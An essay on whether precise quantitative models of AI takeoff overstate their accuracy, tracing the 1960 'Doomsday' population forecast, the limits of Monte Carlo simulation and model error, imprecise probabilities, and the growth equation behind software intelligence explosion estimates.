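# Do Precise Quantitative Models of AI Takeoff Give False Accuracy?

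## Takeoff models and false accuracy

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from noticeably speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability. A takeoff model uses equations and parameter estimates to turn assumptions about AI research into dates, speeds and probabilities for that period. Nobody has observed a takeoff to check these models against. Critics therefore say the models give false accuracy, meaning that their results are more precise than the evidence supports. Defenders answer that an explicit model is still the most disciplined way to think about takeoff, because others can see and correct its assumptions.

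One forecast of the same mathematical kind, about the human population, has already met its date.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a short paper in the journal *Science*, gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day on which the human population would approach infinity. Demographers usually assumed that growth slows as a population gets more crowded. The three authors, who worked at the University of Illinois, assumed the reverse for humans: people communicate and can act together against nature, so a larger population lives better and grows faster. If the growth rate rises with the population in this way, the solution of the equation is a hyperbola,

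N = K / τ^k

where N is the population, τ is the number of years left before a critical date, and K and k are constants. At the critical date τ is zero and N is infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the equation must stop describing reality before it gets there.

*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* fits its equation to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit gives K as 179 billion, k as 0.99 and the critical date as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years. Because k is so close to one, the population doubles roughly every time the number of years left before the critical date halves. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

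The curve matched the historical record well, with a typical error of about 7 percent over two thousand years. By the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula to date the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own margin was about ten years. The fit also had a plausible explanation. *1960*, Alexander's (2019) essay on the paper, describes a loop in which population growth drove technology and technology drove further growth.

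The loop broke in the 1960s, within a few years of publication. World population growth peaked at about 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and then declined, but the formula required it to keep rising, to about 3 percent by 1994. The population total still stayed close to the curve for another 25 years because the fast growth of the 1960s had put it ahead. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in an interview with Gibbs for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), dated the first faltering to around 1993.

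After that, the gap between the formula and the actual population grew quickly. The formula gives about 45 billion people for 15 November 2022, the day the United Nations marked as the arrival of the eight-billionth person. The population is now around 8.3 billion, and DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the prediction failed because von Foerster had not considered that people might choose to have fewer children.

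How seriously the authors meant this is still disputed. According to Cohen, the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. (The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but a hundredth of a year is almost four days, so the authors had some room to choose the day.) Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* and takes its larger point to be that extrapolation from past data fails when a system can regulate itself. MacEachern (2026), who has read von Foerster's archive, is less sure in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. Von Foerster never broke character, and once sent *Science* a withering rebuttal of a letter that its writer had meant as a joke.

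The paper's forecast is conditional. In its subtitle, the population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a news report on the paper, listed other conditions, including that humanity would avoid nuclear war and find an unlimited food supply. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, which at the time meant cutting the birth rate by about half. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The growth condition therefore failed, in the direction the paper had recommended, but people remembered the date rather than the condition.

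This case helps distinguish precision, accuracy and calibration, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. Precision is how finely a forecaster states a result, and a prediction of a particular Friday is very precise. Accuracy is how close the result comes to what happens. The formula was accurate about the size of the population for about thirty years, but it was wrong about the singularity. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent probability will occur. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so a single doomsday date is not enough.

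A date stated to the day, with a margin of five and a half years in the text, is easy to recognise as false accuracy. The problem with the margin is harder to spot. It measures only parameter uncertainty, which is not knowing the right numbers to put into a given equation, and assumes that the hyperbola is correct. It leaves out structural uncertainty, which is not knowing whether the equation has the right form or includes the right causes. Twelve centuries of extra data shrank the margin from 300 years in Charlemagne's time to ten, but the calculation never considered that families might change their behaviour. One hint of trouble was that the formula, run backwards for fun, placed the first human about 200 billion years ago, some eight times the paper's figure for the age of the universe.

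### From population to AI research

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper that Li, Gao and colleagues wrote a month before von Foerster's date, observes that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. In the AI version of the loop, AI systems do part of the work of AI research, which produces better systems that do more of the work. Alexander connects the two versions by arguing that the number of researchers grew more slowly once population growth slowed, and that AI could speed it up again by turning money into researchers.

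A second force slows progress, because the easiest improvements tend to come first and later ones take more effort. In the growth equation that most of this literature uses, the balance between the two forces determines whether progress merely continues or reaches infinity on a definite date, as population does in von Foerster's model.

Researchers distinguish takeoff from timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A forecaster can expect human-level AI soon and slow progress afterwards, or a long wait and then very rapid progress. Researchers also define "fast" in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from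 human-level AI to superintelligence, and counts minutes to days as fast, months to years as moderate, and decades to centuries as slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though even this growth would be extremely rapid by historical standards. A model might forecast that a laboratory will go from human-level AI to superintelligence within days, while the wider economy hardly changes. That would be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition and, so far, no takeoff by Christiano's.

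### How a takeoff model works

The modeller first needs a quantity that represents AI capability. A common choice is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next system with four times as much computation, and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, effective compute has grown twelvefold.

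This is convenient in an equation but hard to translate into anything an AI can do. Modellers often translate it using the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Sarma and colleagues say the trend may be accelerating.

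The model next needs a rule for growth. The rule must specify how much progress a given amount of research effort yields, how much of that effort AI supplies at each level of capability, and how quickly further progress gets harder. It introduces the feedback loop, in which each gain in capability increases the research effort available for the next.

The modeller then needs numbers. Some have solid data behind them, such as the growth in computation used to train leading models, which has been roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Others have very little, and these tend to matter most. Sarma and colleagues judge that the output of Tom Davidson's influential 2023 model depends mainly on how quickly and how completely AI can take over research tasks, both of which are highly uncertain.

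Because nobody knows the right values, the modeller gives each parameter a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each parameter from its range, solves the equations, records the resulting dates, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 runs out of 10,000 reach some milestone before 2030, the model's probability for that milestone is 30 percent. Forecasters may then adjust the figure by judgement. Li and colleagues simulate another source of spread in the dates by holding the parameters fixed and letting research ideas arrive at random moments. Their 1,400 simulated histories reach infinity at different times, whereas the plain equation gives a single date. They add that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

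The main limitation of the Monte Carlo method is that it cannot account for anything missing from a model's equations. Suppose a computer applies it to the population formula, drawing the critical date ten thousand times from a bell curve centred on 2026.87 with a spread of 5.50 years. The resulting distribution looks reasonable, with most dates in the 2020s and early 2030s, but the population becomes infinite in every run. No run includes families who decide to stop at two children, because the formula has no parameter for that decision. Similarly, if a takeoff model's equations omit a bottleneck, widening the parameter ranges will not add it. A modeller can run several rival equations, or reserve some probability for the chance that all of them are wrong, but has to choose the weights by judgement because the simulation cannot produce them.

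### The charge and the defence

The charge of false accuracy has two parts. The first is that the numbers are more precise than the evidence. A takeoff forecast may give a year and a percentage based on a few years of measurements, several guessed parameters, and an equation that nobody has tested in the conditions it describes. Monte Carlo simulation can make this worse, because a smooth distribution seems to cover everything the modeller is uncertain about but covers only what the modeller thought to vary. Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved forecasts of human-level AI with which to measure anyone's calibration. They rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one.

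The other part is about control. A curve with dates suggests that someone can foresee takeoff, knows how long there is to prepare, and knows what would speed it up or slow it down. None of this follows from a probability. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official can learn little from a forecast of a 20 percent chance about whether a particular course of action would change that figure. People also react to events and to the forecasts themselves, which Rocha identifies as the central difficulty in the 1960 paper. Laboratories, investors and governments may respond to an approaching takeoff in ways that no parameter represents, just as families did. On this view, a planner who trusts the model's schedule is worse off than one who knows that no reliable schedule exists.

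Defenders reply that nobody can avoid forecasting. A government that makes no preparations is acting as if takeoff were distant or slow, and one that rushes through emergency powers is acting as if it were near. Both rely on forecasts, but critics can find a forecast's faulty assumptions only if someone has written it down. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their own task impossible but attempted it partly because concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. Eli Lifland, one of the group, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is still valuable to work out specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

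AI Futures (2025), the same group's later model of timelines and takeoff, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. A critic can fairly take the size of that revision as a sign that the first dates were too precise. But because the models gave dates, outsiders could measure the revision, which they could not have done with a general warning that automation was near.

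The 1960 formula supports the defence in a similar way, since anyone can use the published equation to work out when it failed and which assumption was wrong. But the break, visible in growth rates by the early 1970s, took about thirty years to show in the population total. If takeoff is fast, a correction made only after the main forecast fails will come too late to use. The defence therefore depends on finding parts of a model that forecasters can test beforehand.

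## Can an unprecedented event have a probability?

A forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain draws on thousands of earlier days. No such record exists for AI takeoff, and some critics doubt that a 30 percent chance of takeoff by some date means anything. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, a person knows the odds, either from the design of a device such as a roulette wheel or from a long run of similar cases, such as house fires. Under uncertainty, the situation is too unlike others to group with them, so a person can only form an estimate. Knight was writing about business, but takeoff is a case of uncertainty by his classification.

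The boundary is less firm than it sounds, because even an insurer has to decide which cases are similar. It could compare a young woman who owns a sports car with other drivers in her city, drivers her age or owners of the same car. Each group has a different accident rate, and no fact determines which rate is hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that the problem is a matter of degree. They suppose that an estimate of accident risk might vary by 20 percent with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing similar cases is harder for political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom they quote, would still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements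 or forced currency conversions.

The possible comparisons for takeoff are much less alike. A forecaster might compare it with the industrial revolution, with earlier automation of programming, or with the many technologies whose supporters expected too much too soon. These comparisons suggest such different probabilities that the forecast depends mostly on which one the forecaster chooses.

### Three ways to support a probability

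Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a trusted theory, or by asking for trust in the forecaster's own judgement. They find that none of these supports estimates of human extinction from AI, and conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Parts of their argument are weaker when applied to takeoff, which is a different event from extinction.

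Forecasters who use induction have compared human extinction with animal extinctions, past economic transformations and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether superintelligent AI will exist or escape control. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far would not help either. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the count would probably yield a very low figure, and that it would describe today's technology instead of the technology people fear.

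The essay makes one exception, for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Takeoff modellers similarly extend recorded trends in training computation and time horizons to levels that no AI has reached. But while a large asteroid obeys the same mechanics as a small one, research done mostly by AI may not follow the relations that held when humans did nearly all of it. Induction can therefore support many of a takeoff model's inputs, but it gives much less support to the feedback loop that turns them into a takeoff.

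Deduction derives a probability from a theory instead of a record of past events. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Sherlock Holmes, who puts the chance of catching a burglar that night at exactly two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching a known set of six plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them. Nobody understands AI progress that well. Some forecasters have assumed that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimates. This criticism is fair. A takeoff model's probability follows strictly from its equations and parameter ranges, so it is the chance of takeoff by some date *if those premises hold*.

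The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median among forecasters with strong records gave 0.38 percent. Individual answers varied much more than the medians suggest. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

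Narayanan and Kapoor show that forecasters' track records cannot settle this kind of dispute. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent, and so badly exaggerates rare dangers. Because such events happen so seldom, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reliably tell the two apart using the standard logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another common measure.

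This argument is strong for tiny probabilities but much weaker for the middling ones that takeoff models usually give. The number of forecasts needed grows with the fourth power of one over the forecaster's floor for the logarithmic score, and with the sixth power for the Brier score. If the second forecaster never went below 20 percent, the formulas would give roughly 600 and 16,000 forecasts, respectively. Nobody will collect that many forecasts about takeoff itself, but people can do so for the steps towards it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves endorse forecasting AI milestones because forecasters can show skill at it. Whether that skill carries over to takeoff is again the reference class problem.

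The essay also calls subjective probabilities feelings dressed up as numbers, which goes too far. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. They found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly over causes and forecasts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Evidence could change these reasons, even if nobody can yet convert them into a percentage that others must accept.

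### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability that holds only if its premises do can be corrected for the chance that they do not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula. Let X be the event, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the event X if the report's argument A is sound. To estimate P(X), a reader must also judge how likely the argument is to be unsound, and how likely the event would be in that case.

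Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining its calculation would barely change the total.

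One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that such a report contains an error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. Hospital staff make dosing errors in 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though patients' lives can depend on the dose. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

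Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in calculation from flaws in the model and in the theory behind it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of the theory behind it, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth.

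Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the planet. One analysis put the chance of a disaster from an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that it failed somewhere. It did have a gap, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that only survivors can consider the question. The collider had run for five years before anyone noticed. A corrected analysis still found the risk extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking of a later collider, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40. No human reasoning is that reliable, so the figure can only be the result of the calculation, and it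 leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong.

Takeoff probabilities are usually much larger than these. Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters little for moderate probabilities, perhaps turning 10 percent into 10.001 percent, but they assume that arguments rarely fail. An untested equation may fail much more often. If 10,000 simulated runs give a milestone a probability of 30 percent, the sampling error is about half a percentage point. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the equation has the wrong form, and the milestone's probability in that case could be anything from zero to one, the overall figure lies between 27 and 37 percent. If the chance of a wrong equation is 40 percent, the range is 18 to 58 percent. A million runs would cut the sampling error to a twentieth of a point but would not narrow those ranges.

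A takeoff model is least trustworthy when it gives a probability close to 0 or 100 percent, because the model itself may be wrong. If a model gives a 0.1 percent chance that takeoff will begin within a year, and a reader allows a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong and a 5 percent chance of takeoff if it is, the total more than triples to about 0.35 percent. The same reasoning lowers a figure of 99.9 percent.

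Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so any figure corrected for that probability is a guess. That is true, and Ord and colleagues admit that they expect only crude values. They recommend adding a second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses. The safety case for the later collider made three such arguments: black holes should evaporate, any stable ones should keep an electric charge, and stars would not have survived if harmless-looking black holes could grow quickly. Takeoff forecasts rarely have this independence, because models that share a growth equation would all fail if that equation were wrong.

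### A slightly wrong equation

Modellers often answer that every model is wrong and that a close approximation is good enough. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, tried to show that closeness guarantees nothing. They imagine a demon with perfect knowledge and two apprentices who must forecast the fish population of a pond. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equation but has imprecise measurements. The Freshman has the same measurements and an equation that is slightly off. Writing x for the population as a share of the most the pond can hold, the Freshman uses the logistic map, a standard equation in ecology:

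x next week = 4x(1 − x)

The true equation has a small term that the Freshman's equation lacks, and their results after one week never differ by more than 0.005. For example, starting from a population of 0.85344, the Freshman's equation gives 0.50031 and the true equation gives 0.49531.

Each apprentice allows for the imprecise measurements by starting from 1,024 slightly different populations and following all of them forward. After two weeks and after four, the two sets of results largely overlap. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, and the Freshman assigns high probability to populations that will not occur and almost none to the one that will. This happens because the logistic map is chaotic. A small gap doubles each week on average, so a gap of 0.005 grows to the size of the whole range in about eight weeks. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 starting distributions.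 The Freshman's probabilities matched the true ones in about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were roughly as bad as in the first test.

Even the four-week forecasts prove ruinous when, in the next part of the story, the Freshman opens a casino and offers odds based on them. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each and no special knowledge. Each bets a tenth of his money per round on events whose probability, according to the Freshman, falls within one band. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their starting money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million and ran the game from each of the 2,048 starting distributions, most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted beyond 40.

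The Senior Apprentice faces the same chaos, but her spread of results still covers the truth because her equation is right, a protection the Freshman lacks. Frigg and colleagues call the damage from a wrong equation the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect of a wrong starting point. They also reject the usual remedy of averaging over many equations, because nobody can define the set of all possible models, there is no natural mathematical way to spread probability over it, and the equations a modeller tries may not include the true one.

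Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the example proves very little. Frigg and colleagues had generalised from the pond using theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equation leaves its overall pattern of behaviour intact. The three point out that a system therefore lacks this property if even one such change would alter the pattern. Most small changes might still leave the pattern intact, and the errors might be small or slow to appear. Astronomers predict the solar system very well even though it lacks structural stability.

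They also deny that the Freshman's equation is close to the truth. A one-week difference of 0.005 sounds small, but they prove that one can mix any bounded function at all into an equation and keep the one-step difference as small as one likes. "Nearby" equations in this sense include ones with almost any behaviour, so it is no surprise that some of them go badly wrong. Scientists have no particular reason to expect errors like the one in the pond. (Both sides made slips of the kind that Ord and colleagues count. An earlier paper by Frigg's group printed the true equation with a changed sign, which raises the largest one-week difference to 0.04. The algebra in the reply puts the largest difference at x = 0.5, where the two original equations in fact agree.)

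Winsberg and William Goodwin had also argued in 2015 that an argument about how a particular starting state evolves does not apply to climate projections. Unlike a weather forecast, which depends on the state of the air today, a climate projection describes how long-run averages would change under given emissions.

The reply succeeds against the general claim that the slightest structural error ruins a model's probabilities. Frigg and colleagues had themselves called the step from instability to diverging probabilities plausible rather than proved. But the reply does little to support takeoff models, because it defends models that are already close to the truth. Nabergall and colleagues accept that climate models have serious faults where scientists understand a process poorly or represent it crudely, and takeoff models contain many more such processes. Takeoff equations are also sensitive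 in a way unrelated to chaos. A small change in one parameter can determine whether growth becomes explosive or just continues, even though the two curves look alike for years.

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, repeat the hawkmoth argument, but their most useful point does not depend on it. They use "model-land" for the state of mind in which researchers test simulations against other simulations and treat the share of runs with some result as its real-world probability. Whether researchers can escape it depends on the task. In weather-like tasks, such as forecasting tomorrow's oil price, the same method produces hundreds or thousands of forecasts that people can check. In climate-like tasks, there may be only one forecast, or the system may change before anyone faces the question again. One of their examples is the calculation, made before the first nuclear test, of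 whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. For such tasks, they say, experts have to judge whether a model is good enough, because a model's results cannot account for anything it leaves out. If something the model left out happens, which they call a Big Surprise, it invalidates the model's probabilities rather than just shifting them.

Takeoff as a whole is a climate-like task, but some of its parts are closer to weather because forecasters can predict next year's computation or time horizons and check a year later. Accurate predictions of these parts would support a model's inputs, but forecasters would still have to rely on judgement for the rest. Thompson and Smith also warn that extra detail can make a model less accurate, and that people should sometimes set aside even the best available model.

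### Acting without a number

The defenders argue that governments cannot avoid forecasting. For example, suppose a government could spend $1 billion on precautions that would prevent $20 billion of damage if takeoff began by a certain year. If only money matters, the spending is worthwhile when the probability of takeoff by then is above 5 percent. A minister who refuses to spend the money, believing that no such probability exists, makes the same choice as someone who thinks the probability is below 5 percent. Bayesians make this argument against Knight. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a degree of belief, revealed by the bets a person will accept, and choosing a policy for an unprecedented event is a bet of this kind.

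*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related argument using the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch that destroyed it. They had no large set of trials to draw on either. Risk management normally relies on rough, disputed estimates drawn from expert opinion.

The Bayesian reply shows less than its defenders sometimes suggest, because the minister's refusal is equally consistent with a probability of 4 percent and one of 0.01 percent. To choose well, the minister only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 5 percent, so the last two digits of a model's estimate of 31.7 percent don't affect the decision.

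In a 2013 essay on what he called made-up statistics, Scott Alexander argued that putting guesses through a valid calculation can still beat unaided intuition, because people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads. Suppose a medical test detects 90 percent of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people. Many people would conclude that a positive result means a 90 percent chance of illness. If one guesses that 1 percent of people have the disease, the calculation gives about 8 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent, the right answer is about 16 percent, and the estimate of 8 percent is still much closer than 90 percent. This argument supports calculating with rough inputs only if the formula is right, and no takeoff equation has been proven the way Bayes' theorem has.

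Alexander also criticizes what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that because nobody can be sure about the future of AI, everything will probably be fine. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he replies that an imperfect forecast can be wrong in either direction, so the danger may be greater or nearer than predicted. He treats forecasts as fallible evidence that should shift a person's opinion a little.

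Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the fallacy when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about the same unprecedented situation, so their case against such forecasts applies to it. Their political argument is stronger. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, so the burden of proof falls on those who want the restriction. One can accept this argument without believing that takeoff is unlikely or far away.

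### Ranges instead of single numbers

Ignorance is hard to express as a single number. Someone who knows nothing about takeoff might divide the probability evenly between "before 2035" and "not before 2035", which gives a 50 percent chance of takeoff before 2035. Dividing it evenly among "before 2035", "from 2035 to 2050" and "later or never" lowers that chance to 33 percent, even though the person has learned nothing new.

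Many philosophers and statisticians therefore accept imprecise probabilities, in which a person states a lower and an upper figure. For a bet that pays $1 if an event happens, the lower figure is the most the person would pay to buy it, and the upper figure is the least they would accept to sell it. Good evidence narrows the gap between the two. Frigg and colleagues found that the Freshman's casino could stay in business with a similar approach, treating every event as at least 20 percent likely. If the model gave an outcome a 95 percent chance, the casino kept that figure but counted the opposite outcome as 20 percent likely, so the two added up to 115 percent.

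*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies a related method to AI. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face in six has a star, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 17 percent, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. As many as four faces could have stars, so the chance is at most 67 percent, which is the Plausibility. Someone who had to give one probability might say 33 percent, because a third of the visible faces have stars. The gap between 17 and 67 percent measures your ignorance of the other three faces, and it would close if you saw them.

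The same probability can describe very different amounts of evidence, as one of Lohn's examples shows. In a study of extinction risk from AI, a group of worried forecasters gave a probability of 25 percent. They might have meant that they had complete evidence and a quarter of it pointed to catastrophe, or that they had almost no evidence and a quarter of what they had pointed to catastrophe. Plausibility is 25 percent in the first case and 99.7 percent in the second, and an official might well respond differently to each.

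The method has its own problems. Lohn considers two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they instead assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, it falls to 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that experts are still trying to quantify the unknowable. The ends of a range can also be falsely accurate. A wide range may be an honest report of the evidence, but it often leaves a decision open. If the probability of takeoff is somewhere between 1 and 60 percent, the minister with the 5 percent threshold can't tell whether it has been met, but must still decide whether to spend the money.

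### Endpoints without dates

Another way to avoid false accuracy is to predict an outcome without predicting its date or the steps leading to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, without calculating the path of each molecule. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this reasoning to AI. They think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would end in human extinction, and that this is much easier to predict than when or how it would happen. Yudkowsky had earlier criticized a 2020 timelines forecast on similar grounds.

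If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the case for danger does not depend on any takeoff model, so errors in those models do not weaken it. But an endpoint is easy to predict only when a well-tested principle makes nearly every route lead there, as thermodynamics does for ice. Yudkowsky and Soares instead offer arguments about how AI systems acquire goals, which need the same allowance for error as a collider safety report. The endpoint can also be the weaker part of a prediction, as the infinite population was in the 1960 forecast.

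Leaving out the date also makes a prediction harder to test. A model that gives a high probability of takeoff by 2030 will look worse in 2031 if takeoff has not happened. Someone who predicts only the endpoint can keep saying it has not happened yet, so the prediction has to be tested by checking the argument's premises.

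## What growth equations can predict

Every date and percentage a takeoff model produces depends on its growth equation, so that equation is the premise to check. In most recent models, the equation comes from the economics of research and is short enough to derive in full.

### The core equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with no growth in computing hardware. Their estimates rest on an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 as a model of how ideas accumulate:

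dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which modellers usually take to be its efficiency, or how much work it does with a given amount of computation. E is research effort. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort, so if λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β, which rises with effort and falls as past progress uses up the easier ideas.

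In Jones's model humans supply the effort, and growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If AI does all the research, the effort depends on the software. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

Each time A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β, so the net change is a factor of 2^ε. If ε is negative, progress continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the percentage rate keeps rising and growth is superexponential. Many papers express the same balance as the returns ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when ε is above 0.

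For positive ε the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − εgt)^(1/ε)

where A₀ is the starting quality and g is the starting growth rate. The bracket reaches zero, and A reaches infinity, at t = 1/(εg). This is the hyperbola of the 1960 population forecast in different notation. Von Foerster's fitted exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of about 1.01.

### How far the date moves

Chan and colleagues use central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the starting growth rate is 0.154 per month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.5). The explosion comes after about 6.5 months divided by ε.

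| ε | Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | A after six months, starting from 1 | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | × 0.93 | 2.4 | never |
| 0 | none | 2.5 | never |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | 2.6 | 65 months |
| 0.2 | × 1.15 | 2.8 | 32 months |
| 0.39 | × 1.31 | 3.1 | 17 months |
| 0.8 | × 1.74 | 5.4 | 8 months |

Halving ε doubles the time until the explosion. It is also hard to tell from early data whether an explosion is coming. After six months, software on course to explode in under three years is only about 10 percent better than software that will never explode, and nobody measures software quality that precisely.

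Small disagreements about the inputs matter just as much. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, ε would be −0.01 and there would be no explosion.

Chan and colleagues' headline result is finite. They predict that if r stays at the estimated level and no other bottleneck appears, AI progress will be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace will take about five weeks. In the continuous equation, the growth rate has doubled halfway to the explosion date and is ten times its starting value when 90 percent of the time has passed. With ε at 0.39, the tenfold increase comes at 15 months, when software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency then reaches infinity in another seven weeks.

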